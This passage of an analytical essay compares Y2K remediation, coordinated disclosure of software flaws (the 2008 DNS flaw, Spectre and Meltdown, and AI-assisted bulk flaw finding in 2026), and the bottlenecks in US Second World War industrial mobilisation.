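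Quiggin answers that if every device needed its own check, one country's checks could not have protected another. He also asks why Australia didn't copy other countries if copying worked. But somebody had to build the tools and test the first power stations, and the countries that depended most on computers had the most to lose by waiting. These reasons justify an early start on critical systems in those countries, but not the official Australian advice to check microwave ovens.

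Embedded chips are the clearest example of misjudged danger. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The Senate committee argued that the spending was justified by the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999, when the threat seemed real and inaction too risky. That is a fair defense of the early decisions, but a weaker one of continuing to check minor devices after the evidence had changed.

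According to Quiggin, officials had little reason to change course. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for any failure. In English-speaking countries, where people injured by a known risk can readily sue, the employer might also face a lawsuit. Nobody was likely to be punished for spending too much. Fear of blame and lawsuits sped up the repair of important systems, but it also led organizations to repair unimportant ones.

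The alarm about Y2K also did harm. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the Australian Treasury's view that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. At least one bank somewhere in the world ran out of cash and closed for a day.

Repairing large systems that depended on dates was probably justified, because independent checks kept finding real faults in them. Replying to readers 25 years later, Quiggin himself agreed that the repair had succeeded for large organizations with such systems. One reader had worked on laboratory software used for millions of patients in Queensland and remembered finding faults that would have affected it. But much of the money went on systems that could have waited. Nobody knows how much, because no government seriously compared the costs with the benefits afterwards.

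### A finite problem

GAO hoped the government would apply the lessons of Y2K to computer security. In comments on a draft of GAO's 2000 report, OMB said that Y2K had been much simpler than security because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, while the technical threat to security changes rapidly. OMB added that Y2K had not required long-term research, so the same approach might or might not work for other problems.

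The Y2K fault was the same in December 1999 as in 1985, and repairs did not make it take a new form, so a system that passed a good Y2K test would stay repaired. An adaptive threat changes in response to the defense or while the defense is being built, so a computer that is secure against this year's attackers may be vulnerable to next year's. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique and finite, but it thought that strong central leadership, which it credited for much of the success, would also help with computer security.

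## Repairing shared software flaws in secret

Programmers could discuss the Y2K bug openly because no attacker was waiting to exploit it. But a public warning about a security flaw also reaches attackers, who may act on it before users can protect themselves. Researchers and software companies therefore practice coordinated disclosure, in which they tell suppliers about a flaw privately so that repairs are ready before the flaw becomes public.

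Some of these repairs have taken months to prepare and weeks more to reach most computers. In 2026, AI systems began finding flaws far faster than people could check and repair them.

### From private report to installed repair

A person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the supplier first. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the report goes to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes how the AI company Anthropic reports flaws that its models find. A human researcher generally confirms each flaw before the company reports it, and the report includes a suggested repair where possible. If the maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator.

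The finder and the supplier then decide who else should know. When many products share a flaw, their suppliers have to release repairs together. Otherwise an attacker could compare the first repaired product with its older version, find the flaw, and attack the products that were still unrepaired. But each additional organization told makes a leak more likely. If each one had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15% with 16 organizations and 63% with 100.

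The suppliers have a limited time to write and test the repair, usually called a patch, before the finder publishes the flaw. Under Anthropic's policy for reports made from January 2027, the deadline is 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target falls to seven days.

Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The deployment interval ends when the patch is released, and the coverage interval ends when most affected computers have it.

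### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a faster way to stream video when he found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS). DNS converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach them. Attackers could have used the flaw to send people to false websites or intercept their e-mail. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), the fault was in the design of DNS itself, so no single company could repair it.

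Kaminsky telephoned Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit that supports the most commonly used DNS software. Vixie said Kaminsky took 20 seconds to explain the problem and another 20 to answer his objections. On 31 March, 16 experts and suppliers met at a Microsoft office in Redmond, Washington, many still not knowing why they were there, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet we have a problem*. Sophos, a security company, also credits US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, with helping to bring the suppliers together.

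The group chose a stopgap that would fix most of the problem, be fairly easy to install and avoid revealing the exact flaw. The suppliers released it together on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw for 30 days, and planned to explain it at a conference in Las Vegas on 6 August.

The flaw stayed secret for the 99 days before the release but got out within the 30 days after it. Administrators had to decide, without knowing exactly what the flaw was, whether to change a system that their whole organization depended on. The patch also did not work properly with certain firewalls. Some researchers suspected that Kaminsky was promoting his talk. He explained the flaw by telephone to two of them, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, and convinced both.

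Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought open speculation would help people understand the danger, then published his own guess at the flaw. During the discussion that followed, a detailed explanation appeared on a site hosted by Ptacek's employer. It soon came down, but copies had already spread. Within days, a project that designs sample attacks for security testing released two that used the flaw. Shortly afterwards, attackers took over some of AT&T's servers and showed people a fake Google home page filled with their own advertisements.

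Kaminsky ran a website where visitors could test whether they were protected. In the days after the release, 86% of visitors were not, and VentureBeat later reported that more than half were still unprotected. The site's visitors were not a random sample, but the drop suggests that the patch was spreading quickly. In his talk on 6 August, Kaminsky said that 70% of the 500 largest American companies had patched their systems and another 15% were working on it. Internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers. But 30% to 40% of the internet's name servers, the computers that answer DNS requests, were still vulnerable 29 days after the release.

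Secrecy before 8 July did users little harm, because there was no patch yet to install. After the release it had a real drawback, as Flake rightly said, because administrators were asked to trust a warning they could not check. But the leak gave attackers working methods while many servers were unprotected, so it is hard to argue that publishing the details on the first day would have been safer.

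### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for serious flaws in widely used products, told Intel about design flaws in computer processors. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, could let attackers steal sensitive information from a computer's memory. The affected companies confirmed the flaws, tested their likely effects and worked together on protections, according to Wiley Connect's *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk*.

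Project Zero normally gave suppliers 90 days, which would have run out by the end of September 2017. It extended the deadline because the flaws and their remedies were so complex, according to SecurityWeek. The public learned of the flaws on 3 January 2018, about seven months after the first report.

Government agencies that coordinate such warnings learned of the flaws at the same time as everybody else. None of the companies that a House committee questioned had told US-CERT or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a similar body at Carnegie Mellon University, about them. Intel, however, had reportedly told a group of customers that included Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

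The Senate Commerce Committee wrote to 12 organizations and held a hearing on 11 July 2018. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said only IBM reported contacting the US government before the flaws were made public. If the House committee's information was also right, IBM must have contacted some other part of the government. CyberScoop reported that Thune called the delays and failures to notify "a big mistake". Intel declined to testify.

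Intel said it did not tell the authorities about the flaws because hackers had not exploited them, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. The company also said it had followed guidelines that US-CERT supported. The first argument is weak, because the purpose of coordinated disclosure is to prepare before attackers strike. A better argument would have been that every additional party could leak. But US-CERT took part in the 2008 DNS repair, and that flaw stayed secret until the patch was ready. This shows that the government can be told without a leak, though one case does not prove that telling it is safe.

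### Waiting for users to install the repair

Silvanovich (2026), in Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the time between a fix's release and its installation by users the "patch gap". A few programmers can repair a shared program for everybody, but shortening the gap depends on each organization that runs the program, which has to find its own copies, test the patch with its other software and perhaps interrupt its service.

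Attackers took an average of 7 days to exploit a flaw in 2025, down from 63 days in 2018, according to findings by the security company Mandiant reported in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026). If the count starts at about the time of the patch, an organization that took 30 days to install it would have been protected about a month before the average attack in 2018, but about three weeks after it in 2025. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to attack as zero. She calls this an imperfect but reasonable model, because AI helps attackers work out a flaw from its repair.

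Recent evidence on installation is less direct. A survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery measured security teams' backlogs, not how long they took to install fixes. Three in four teams said their backlog of reported flaws had grown over the past year. Most large enterprises had more than a thousand unexamined findings, and about a quarter had more than ten thousand. Nearly half of the teams at organizations with 5,000 or more employees closed or postponed findings without fully checking them. Among teams that skipped full checks, 57% said at least three-quarters of the findings they did check were real. Some of the unchecked findings are probably real too, though teams may check the likeliest ones first.

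Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that better tools may not solve this, because a large share of companies neither bear the losses from attacks nor invest in protection quickly enough. Comparisons of whether an improvement in AI helps attackers or defenders more often assume that defenders do both. Murphy and Stone call these companies "trailing-edge organizations". They spend very little on security, and attackers with AI will be able to find more weaknesses in the systems these companies rely on. Small organizations with thin security budgets often include providers of critical infrastructure. A small water company, for example, might lose less from an attack than its customers would, so it has less reason to pay for protection than they would want.

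A defensive AI tool could help a company like that only if somebody there used it. Organizations that lag behind may benefit more from having a supplier install updates automatically than from a better way of finding flaws.

### Finding flaws in bulk

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The project gave a group of organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic (2026) said that such models could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In June, the company added about 150 organizations and said it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

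Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thought it was an undercount. Outsiders cannot check it because, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, partners often repair their own products quietly.

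Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow. Its models find possible flaws, called candidates. Outside security firms try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports for maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check, including when maintainers ask for them. The May totals of reports and patches below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

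| Open-source flaws, running total | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because 3,225 of the reports had not passed an independent check and may include false alarms. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

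Much of the delay came before maintainers received any reports. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Anthropic calls human checking the bottleneck. Maintainers were also short of time, and in May some asked the company to slow down. Finding flaws faster therefore lengthened the queues for both checking and repair, much as rewriting code faster would have lengthened the queue for Y2K testing.

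Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably understates the repair time, because it can include only flaws already patched, and maintainers had by then patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of the others had been reported recently, and some would presumably take much longer than two weeks.

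Companies repaired flaws in their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to repair their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

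Critics have questioned the program's value. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. In November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 candidates. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who had never seen most of the candidates. The count also comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, while its summary of the same date lists 629 patches, which is still only an eighth of the flaws reported.

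VulnCheck's evidence on quality is more troubling. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. But Anthropic also runs OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. Of the 34 published OSS Scanner reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had not yet judged nine. Results from one project are not enough to establish an error rate for the whole service, but each wrong report took up a maintainer's time.

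VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. But attackers would also have few flaws to use if secret repairs had succeeded. Like the quiet outcome of Y2K, the low count can't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI began a similar program, Daybreak, on 11 May 2026. It combines AI models with Codex Security, a tool for finding, checking and repairing flaws (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*). In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two new levels of access for approved defenders and a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's engineers had used that model to find two high-severity flaws in Chrome, which Google patched, and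 that another internal project had found three critical flaws in a popular database. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidized access. Five flaws are too few to compare OpenAI's speed of repair with Anthropic's, and the subsidy will not by itself pay anyone to check and install patches.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their disclosure deadlines. Since 2021, Project Zero had given suppliers up to 90 days to repair a flaw and another 30 for users to install the patch. It now publishes a flaw after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and will cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the period for its most serious findings from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027.

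Both organizations argue that other people are now more likely to find the same flaw. If an attacker has a 2% chance of finding it in any month, the chance of discovery is about 6% over 90 days and 2% over 30, so a shorter deadline helps little. At 20% a month, the chances are 49% and 20%. These monthly rates are hypothetical, and neither organization has published a measured one. VulnCheck found that duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. This may support the organizations' argument, but Anthropic updates the list in large batches, so part of the rise could be delayed record-keeping.

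A shorter deadline can also do harm if the repair is late, because publication tells every attacker about the flaw at once, whereas an attacker who finds it alone may use it against some victims. Suppliers consulted by Project Zero therefore asked for a gradual change. They also warned that a harsh deadline could push less serious flaws ahead of worse ones, or make some suppliers stop trying to meet it. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

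Anthropic had not published some serious flaws that were past its 90-day deadline, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The new policy also allows extra time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and does not apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Project Zero still expects to make rare exceptions like the one for Spectre and Meltdown. These exceptions are sensible, but they mean that some of the systems that take longest to repair will be under the least pressure to speed up.

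Some defenses work without a patch. A supplier can temporarily switch off the faulty part of a program while it prepares a repair, and an organization can require a second proof of identity at login, which may stop some attacks on unpatched software. These measures do not remove the flaw, but a well-run organization can adopt some of them before anyone has found it.

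## Converting industry: United States war production

A software supplier can send one repair to every user at almost no cost, but every extra tank or bomber needs more steel, aluminum and labor. To arm itself and its allies in the Second World War, the United States therefore had to build new factories, convert old ones and train workers who had never made a weapon. Production peaked in November 1943, 23 months after Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The buildup took more than five years if counted from 1938, when Britain and France began ordering American aircraft.

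### Targets, orders and plants

In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 men, and soldiers on maneuvers carried broomsticks instead of rifles, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman 1996). American factories built only 3,100 aircraft in 1937. The armed forces did have plans, because Congress had told the War Department in 1920 to prepare for industrial mobilization. The Naval History and Heritage Command traces the country's economic victory to that preparation, but Gropman writes that the planners wrongly expected mobilization to go more smoothly than it had in 1917.

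Foreign orders gave aircraft makers work and helped pay for new plants before Congress was willing to spend much. They also made mass production harder, since each buyer wanted a different version. In 1940 the Douglas company was making seven variations of one aircraft for seven customers.

In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Franklin Roosevelt called on industry to prepare to build 50,000 aircraft a year, which then seemed out of reach. But nobody told the commission advising him on production what kinds of aircraft to order, or how many of each, and companies needed to know the kind before they could buy the tools to build it. In the second half of 1940, Congress voted $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, about nine times what the Army and Navy spent in a year in the late 1930s.

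Companies hesitated to build weapons factories that might be worthless when the war ended, or if the United States stayed out of it, so the government offered a tax break that let them write off the cost of a new munitions plant over five years. A company would normally have deducted the cost of a $10 million factory over 20 years, at $0.5 million a year. Now it could deduct $2 million a year and recover much more of its money before the war ended. The measure passed the Senate Finance Committee in July 1940 by 11 votes to 10. After Pearl Harbor the government paid for most new factories itself, which Gropman thinks Roosevelt could not have persuaded Congress to do in 1940.

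The War Production Board (WPB), which directed war output from January 1942, later estimated production for each year. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reproduces its figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Year | Munitions, $ billion at 1943 costs | Growth on previous year | Munitions plus war construction and new plant, $ billion | Share that was construction and plant |
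|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | – | 10.8 | 74% |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 3.0 times | 30.1 | 72% |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 3.7 times | 66.1 | 52% |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 1.8 times | 79.8 | 29% |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 1.1 times | 73.6 | 17% |

Before the United States entered the war, nearly three-quarters of this spending went on buildings and equipment. Germany instead made more weapons in the factories it already had. Its output rose slowly after 1940 and sped up in 1943, but by then the Allies were too far ahead.

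The size of the American head start therefore depends on whether one counts factories as well as finished weapons. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that the country was far from mobilized at Pearl Harbor. Barely 5% of its real defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by then, and factories had finished only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft they would build. Those are fair measures of finished weapons, but counting only finished aircraft understates what the early spending achieved, because factories started in 1941 were producing aircraft in 1943. In the War Production Board's wider series, which includes factories and stops at 1944, about 16% of the spending came before 1942.

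### Two starting points

| Event | Date | Months from Pearl Harbor | Months from mid-1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt calls for 50,000 aircraft a year | May 1940 | −19 | 23 |
| Roosevelt creates the WPB | January 1942 | 1 | 43 |
| Civilian car production ends | February 1942 | 2 | 44 |
| New weapons reach the forces in large numbers | Late 1942 | about 11 | about 53 |
| Munitions production peaks | November 1943 | 23 | 65 |

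The fourth date comes from *Wartime Lessons for Industrial Mobilization in a Time of Pandemic* (Biddle and Biddle 2020), which two military historians wrote in the first weeks of the COVID-19 emergency to warn that converting factories takes longer than people remember. Yearly output was slightly higher in 1944 than in 1943 only because factories ran near their peak rate for most of 1944.

Historians disagree about whether the United States could have mobilized faster. Gropman thinks it could have produced more weapons sooner and perhaps shortened the war. He notes that it had abundant raw materials and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers, while Britain and the Soviet Union performed outstandingly under attack. Field finds it hard to see how mobilization after Pearl Harbor could have been more immediate. Both may be right, because most of the delays Gropman describes began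 before Pearl Harbor. By 1944, American factories were making 96,000 aircraft a year, almost double the goal that had seemed impossible in 1940.

### Everything is urgent

The government first tried to direct materials by rating contracts. An agency marked each contract A, B or C, with ten numbered grades within each letter, and a manufacturer had to finish an A-1 job before an A-2 job. Officials soon learned that nobody would blame them for a late project if they had given it the top rating, so they rated nearly everything A-1. Contractors passed the same rating to their suppliers. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later had to add ratings above those.

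Priority ratings determine which orders are filled first, but they do not increase supply. If mills can make 100 tons of steel and customers hold top-rated orders for 140 tons, 40 tons of those orders will go unfilled, and the mills cannot use the ratings to choose which. An A-1 rating no longer guaranteed delivery, and its holder still had to find a mill with steel to sell.

Officials also lacked basic figures. An Army and Navy office estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war. The real requirement was nearly a million tons, 40 times as much.

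Roosevelt was slow to put anyone in charge. Between August 1939 and January 1942 he set up one production agency after another, several of them with overlapping powers. Even the War Production Board was weaker than it looked. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, soon let the Army and Navy place orders without the board's approval, perhaps because his staff could not have checked so many contracts. No one but Roosevelt could settle disputes between powerful agencies until May 1943, when a new Office of War Mobilization could do so with his explicit support.

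### Ending civilian car production

American manufacturers made 4.7 million cars in 1937, 78% of the world's total. Their plants and workers were an enormous reserve for war production, but in 1941 customers had money to spend again and carmakers wanted to sell to them. That July, Leon Henderson, who ran the government's price control office, ordered a cut in future car production. The industrialists at another agency, the Office of Production Management, claimed the decision was theirs, and in August Roosevelt gave that office authority over civilian supply.

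The government then tightened the limits in stages. A new supply board decided to cut car production starting on 30 November 1941. In October it stopped nonessential building and told manufacturers to remove copper from almost all civilian products. On the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, Nelson and his colleagues agreed that converting the whole car industry was their first and biggest task. Civilian car production ended about two months later, seven months after the argument over cutting it began.

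Converting industry also meant finding out which companies could make which weapons. A month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who led the Office of Production Management, was still asking carmakers which of them could make machine guns, or knew somebody who could. The story comes from the journalist Bruce Catton, a critic of the industrialists, but it suggests how little officials knew about the factories they were trying to convert.

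Americans did not become poorer overall, even without new cars. J.W. Mason and Andrew Bossie of the Roosevelt Institute found that almost none of the rise in military production came from reducing civilian consumption, according to The Week's *In a war on climate change, America can have solar panels*. That result depends on official wartime prices, but economists such as Robert Higgs doubt that those prices are a good measure of what civilians were getting.

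### Machine tools, steel and aluminum

Machine tools cut and shape metal, and a factory needs them before it can make an engine or a gun. A 1941 survey of the aircraft industry found that the machine tool shortage was the most serious in defense production. Makers of machine tools also needed them to expand, so the shortage limited how fast they could increase output. Their output eventually grew more than sixfold. Part of the shortage arose because companies did not know who had spare machines. Firms converting to war work greased their old machines and put them in storage, while a company down the street might be searching desperately for the same model.

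In 1939 Roosevelt's first advisory board reported that the country did not need to expand its steel or aluminum capacity. By 1942 essential uses of steel came to 117% of the country's maximum output, Time reported. The Higgins shipyard had to give up a contract to build cargo ships about six months after Pearl Harbor for lack of steel.

Biddle and Biddle attribute the steel shortage partly to a lack of scrap metal. Mills needed some 32 million tons of scrap in 1942 to keep output from falling below the previous year's. Brokers were hoarding 2 million tons in the hope of forcing up the legal maximum price of $20 a ton. Meanwhile, scrapyard workers had left for better-paid jobs in factories, which then ran short of steel because there was too little scrap.

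The aluminum shortage was easier to solve with money. Alcoa, the leading producer, had drawn criticism for expanding too slowly before the war. It began building when the government's Defense Plant Corporation offered contracts with good profits and little risk, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. The rubber shortage could not be fixed as quickly, because the United States grew almost no rubber. By April 1942 Japanese conquests had cut off nearly all supplies of natural rubber, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Many people had foreseen this danger and knew the remedies, including stockpiles and synthetic rubber.

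### Were the targets possible?

In early 1942 the armed forces were ordering more than the economy could produce. According to HistoryNet, the Army's purchasing agencies signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the materials available. Manufacturers then exaggerated their needs to get a larger share of them. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone".

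Ordering too much can reduce the number of finished weapons. A shipyard with enough steel for 60 ships, for example, can finish all 60 if it starts only those. If it starts 100 and divides the steel equally, every ship stops at 60% complete. Real yards did not divide steel this evenly, but half-built factories and ships did tie up materials that could have finished others.

Simon Kuznets, an economist at the WPB, raised the problem in a memo in March 1942. He and his colleague Robert Nathan used estimates of gross national product, the total value of what a country produces, which were then a new idea. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, describes how they combined these with estimates of the labor force to show that the first war plans were infeasible. The basic reasoning is subtraction. If an economy can produce $150 billion of goods and civilians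 need at least $80 billion, the war can have no more than $70 billion, however many contracts the armed forces sign. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

The War Department resisted because it did not want civilian economists deciding how large an army the country could support. But Kuznets and Nathan immediately affected war spending in 1942 and 1943, and the minimum civilian living standard they identified shaped the war economy until it ended. Their work also reduced the number of things competing for steel, which may have sped up production as much as a new mill would have, since no new mill could have been ready that year.

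### The Controlled Materials Plan

The government's best-known answer to the shortages was the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminum. Nelson announced it on 2 November 1942, according to the Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942). Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain how it worked:

1. Each main buyer, such as the Army, Navy or Maritime Commission, told the WPB how much of each metal it needed.
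2. The WPB compared the total with the expected supply and gave each buyer an allotment.
3. Each buyer had to fit its plans to that allotment and divide it among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed numbered allotments, which worked like ration tickets, to their suppliers, and finally to the mills that filled the orders.

A buyer could no longer get metal just by giving a contract a high rating. If the Navy wanted more steel for destroyers, it had to take the steel from something else it was building. In the last quarter of 1943, buyers requested 19.6 million short tons of ordinary carbon steel, 27.5% more than the estimated supply. The WPB allotted them about 85% of their request.

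Many historians have credited the plan with rescuing war production. Eliot Janeway, the most influential of them, pointed to the rise in munitions output from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. But the plan only partly took effect on 1 April 1943 and became compulsory on 1 July (U.S. Naval Institute 1943). Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly output that munitions production had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July, and the plan cannot have caused increases that came before it.

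They also tested for dates when growth changed speed. Growth in total munitions output sped up in January 1942 and slowed around the end of 1943. Growth in ammunition output sped up again in February 1943, before the plan began. They then estimated the plan's effect using data from January 1942 to the peak, allowing for falling unemployment. The estimate was positive for most kinds of weapon but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

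In the third quarter of 1943, buyers passed only 93% of their carbon steel allotments on to their main contractors, which also suggests that steel was not desperately scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October. Both then declined because orders fell, not because the mills could not make more.

Contractors could have started preparing for the plan as soon as Nelson announced it, which would move some of its effect into early 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, because few people trusted the WPB by then. Business Week put the word "final" in quotation marks when it reported the final plan. A company expecting strict rationing in eight months also had a reason to hoard steel in the meantime. Their reply is sensible, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, such as agencies dropping weak projects early.

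The plan took eight months to become compulsory after it was announced, largely, it seems, because the War Production Board struggled to find people who understood materials control and would move to Washington. It was simpler than the plan it replaced, which had covered many more materials and left more decisions to the board. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see it as a retreat from central planning, but their evidence does not show that the government should have left allocation alone in early 1942, when the scramble for steel was at its worst.

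### Learning on the line

New workers and new products made factories less efficient at first. Experienced workers in aircraft plants spent much of 1942 training recruits, which lowered output per hour. Productivity rose sharply in 1943 as new plants opened, each concentrating on a single model. Total aircraft production peaked in March 1944.

The Maritime Commission, which built cargo vessels including the standardized Liberty ships, recorded the labor hours spent on every ship. Output per hour fell at the start of its program and rose steadily from late 1942. Economists studying these records attribute most of the gain to building the same design many times. Former shipyard workers said that yards in a separate destroyer program saved time by using standard templates to cut parts instead of measuring each one. Yards that repeated one design also didn't have to spend time learning new ones.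 The hurry caused problems too, including profiteering and cracks in welded hulls.

Manufacturers could learn from production only after they started building, so learning could not have removed the delay between the first contracts and the first large deliveries. Kuznets estimated that even in the first half of 1943, war industries were only about 75% as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. Tank manufacturers were still working out how to make tanks and had not had the years of improvement that tractor manufacturers had.

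### Did the war make industry more productive?

The falling cost of ships and aircraft has led many people to think that the war made American industry more efficient. Field argues that it did the reverse. He measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. With growth rates in percent a year, his calculation is:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labor growth

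Manufacturing capital, including government-owned plant, grew 6.75% a year between 1941 and 1948. To keep productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) level, output had to grow about 2 points a year faster than 0.7 times labor growth. It grew more slowly than that, and productivity fell 1.4% a year, after rising about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, gives a steeper fall of 5.1% a year for 1941–45, which compounds to a loss of about 18%.

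Productivity can fall overall even while costs fall on each production line. Suppose a bomber costs $100,000 at first and $60,000 by the end of its production run. The factory then switches to a better bomber, which costs $300,000 at first and $180,000 by the end. If the new bomber is worth only two of the old ones, the factory ends up spending $90,000 for what had cost $60,000. If it is worth three, the cost is the same as before.

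The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24 it followed, and it flew farther and carried more. Nobody can tell from market prices how many B-24s one B-29 was worth, because only the government bought either plane. Munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing in 1944, so Field's figures for the war years depend heavily on an assumption about munitions prices. He acknowledges this and relies more on 1941 and 1948, when factories mostly made ordinary goods.

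The economist Robert Gordon argues that the war laid the foundations for postwar growth, a view that Alexander Field set out to refute. Field's best evidence may be that producers switched products, so a shipyard that had become very good at cutting plates for one ship lost the benefit when it stopped building that ship. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls Field's book persuasively argued, even though it contradicts what he had learned about the wartime "production miracle".

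Falling costs on the assembly line are therefore a poor explanation for how quickly total output grew. Even with less efficient factories, a country can quickly make far more weapons if it builds more factories, hires more people and works longer hours.

### Why it was fast

Idle workers and factories gave the mobilization room to grow. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, and the Roosevelt Institute (2020) argues that production can expand much more in response to demand than economists usually believe. In *From Plowshares to Swords*, Rockoff (1995) argues that unemployed resources help explain growth before the United States entered the war but mattered relatively little afterward. His later work with Landon-Lane partly conflicts with that view, because they found that munitions output grew faster in months when more people were out of work. But unemployment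 fell throughout 1942 and 1943 while growth slowed, so the two would have moved together even if one did not cause the other.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff prefer to compare 1942 with the California gold rush. The government offered to buy weapons at attractive prices and to pay for the factories, and businesses and workers rushed in. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942. In southern Indiana, a new gunpowder plant drew so many job seekers that a town of 800 grew to 15,000 people, many of them without work or housing. In their view, weapons were delayed mostly by the time needed to build plants, and no agency could have removed that delay.

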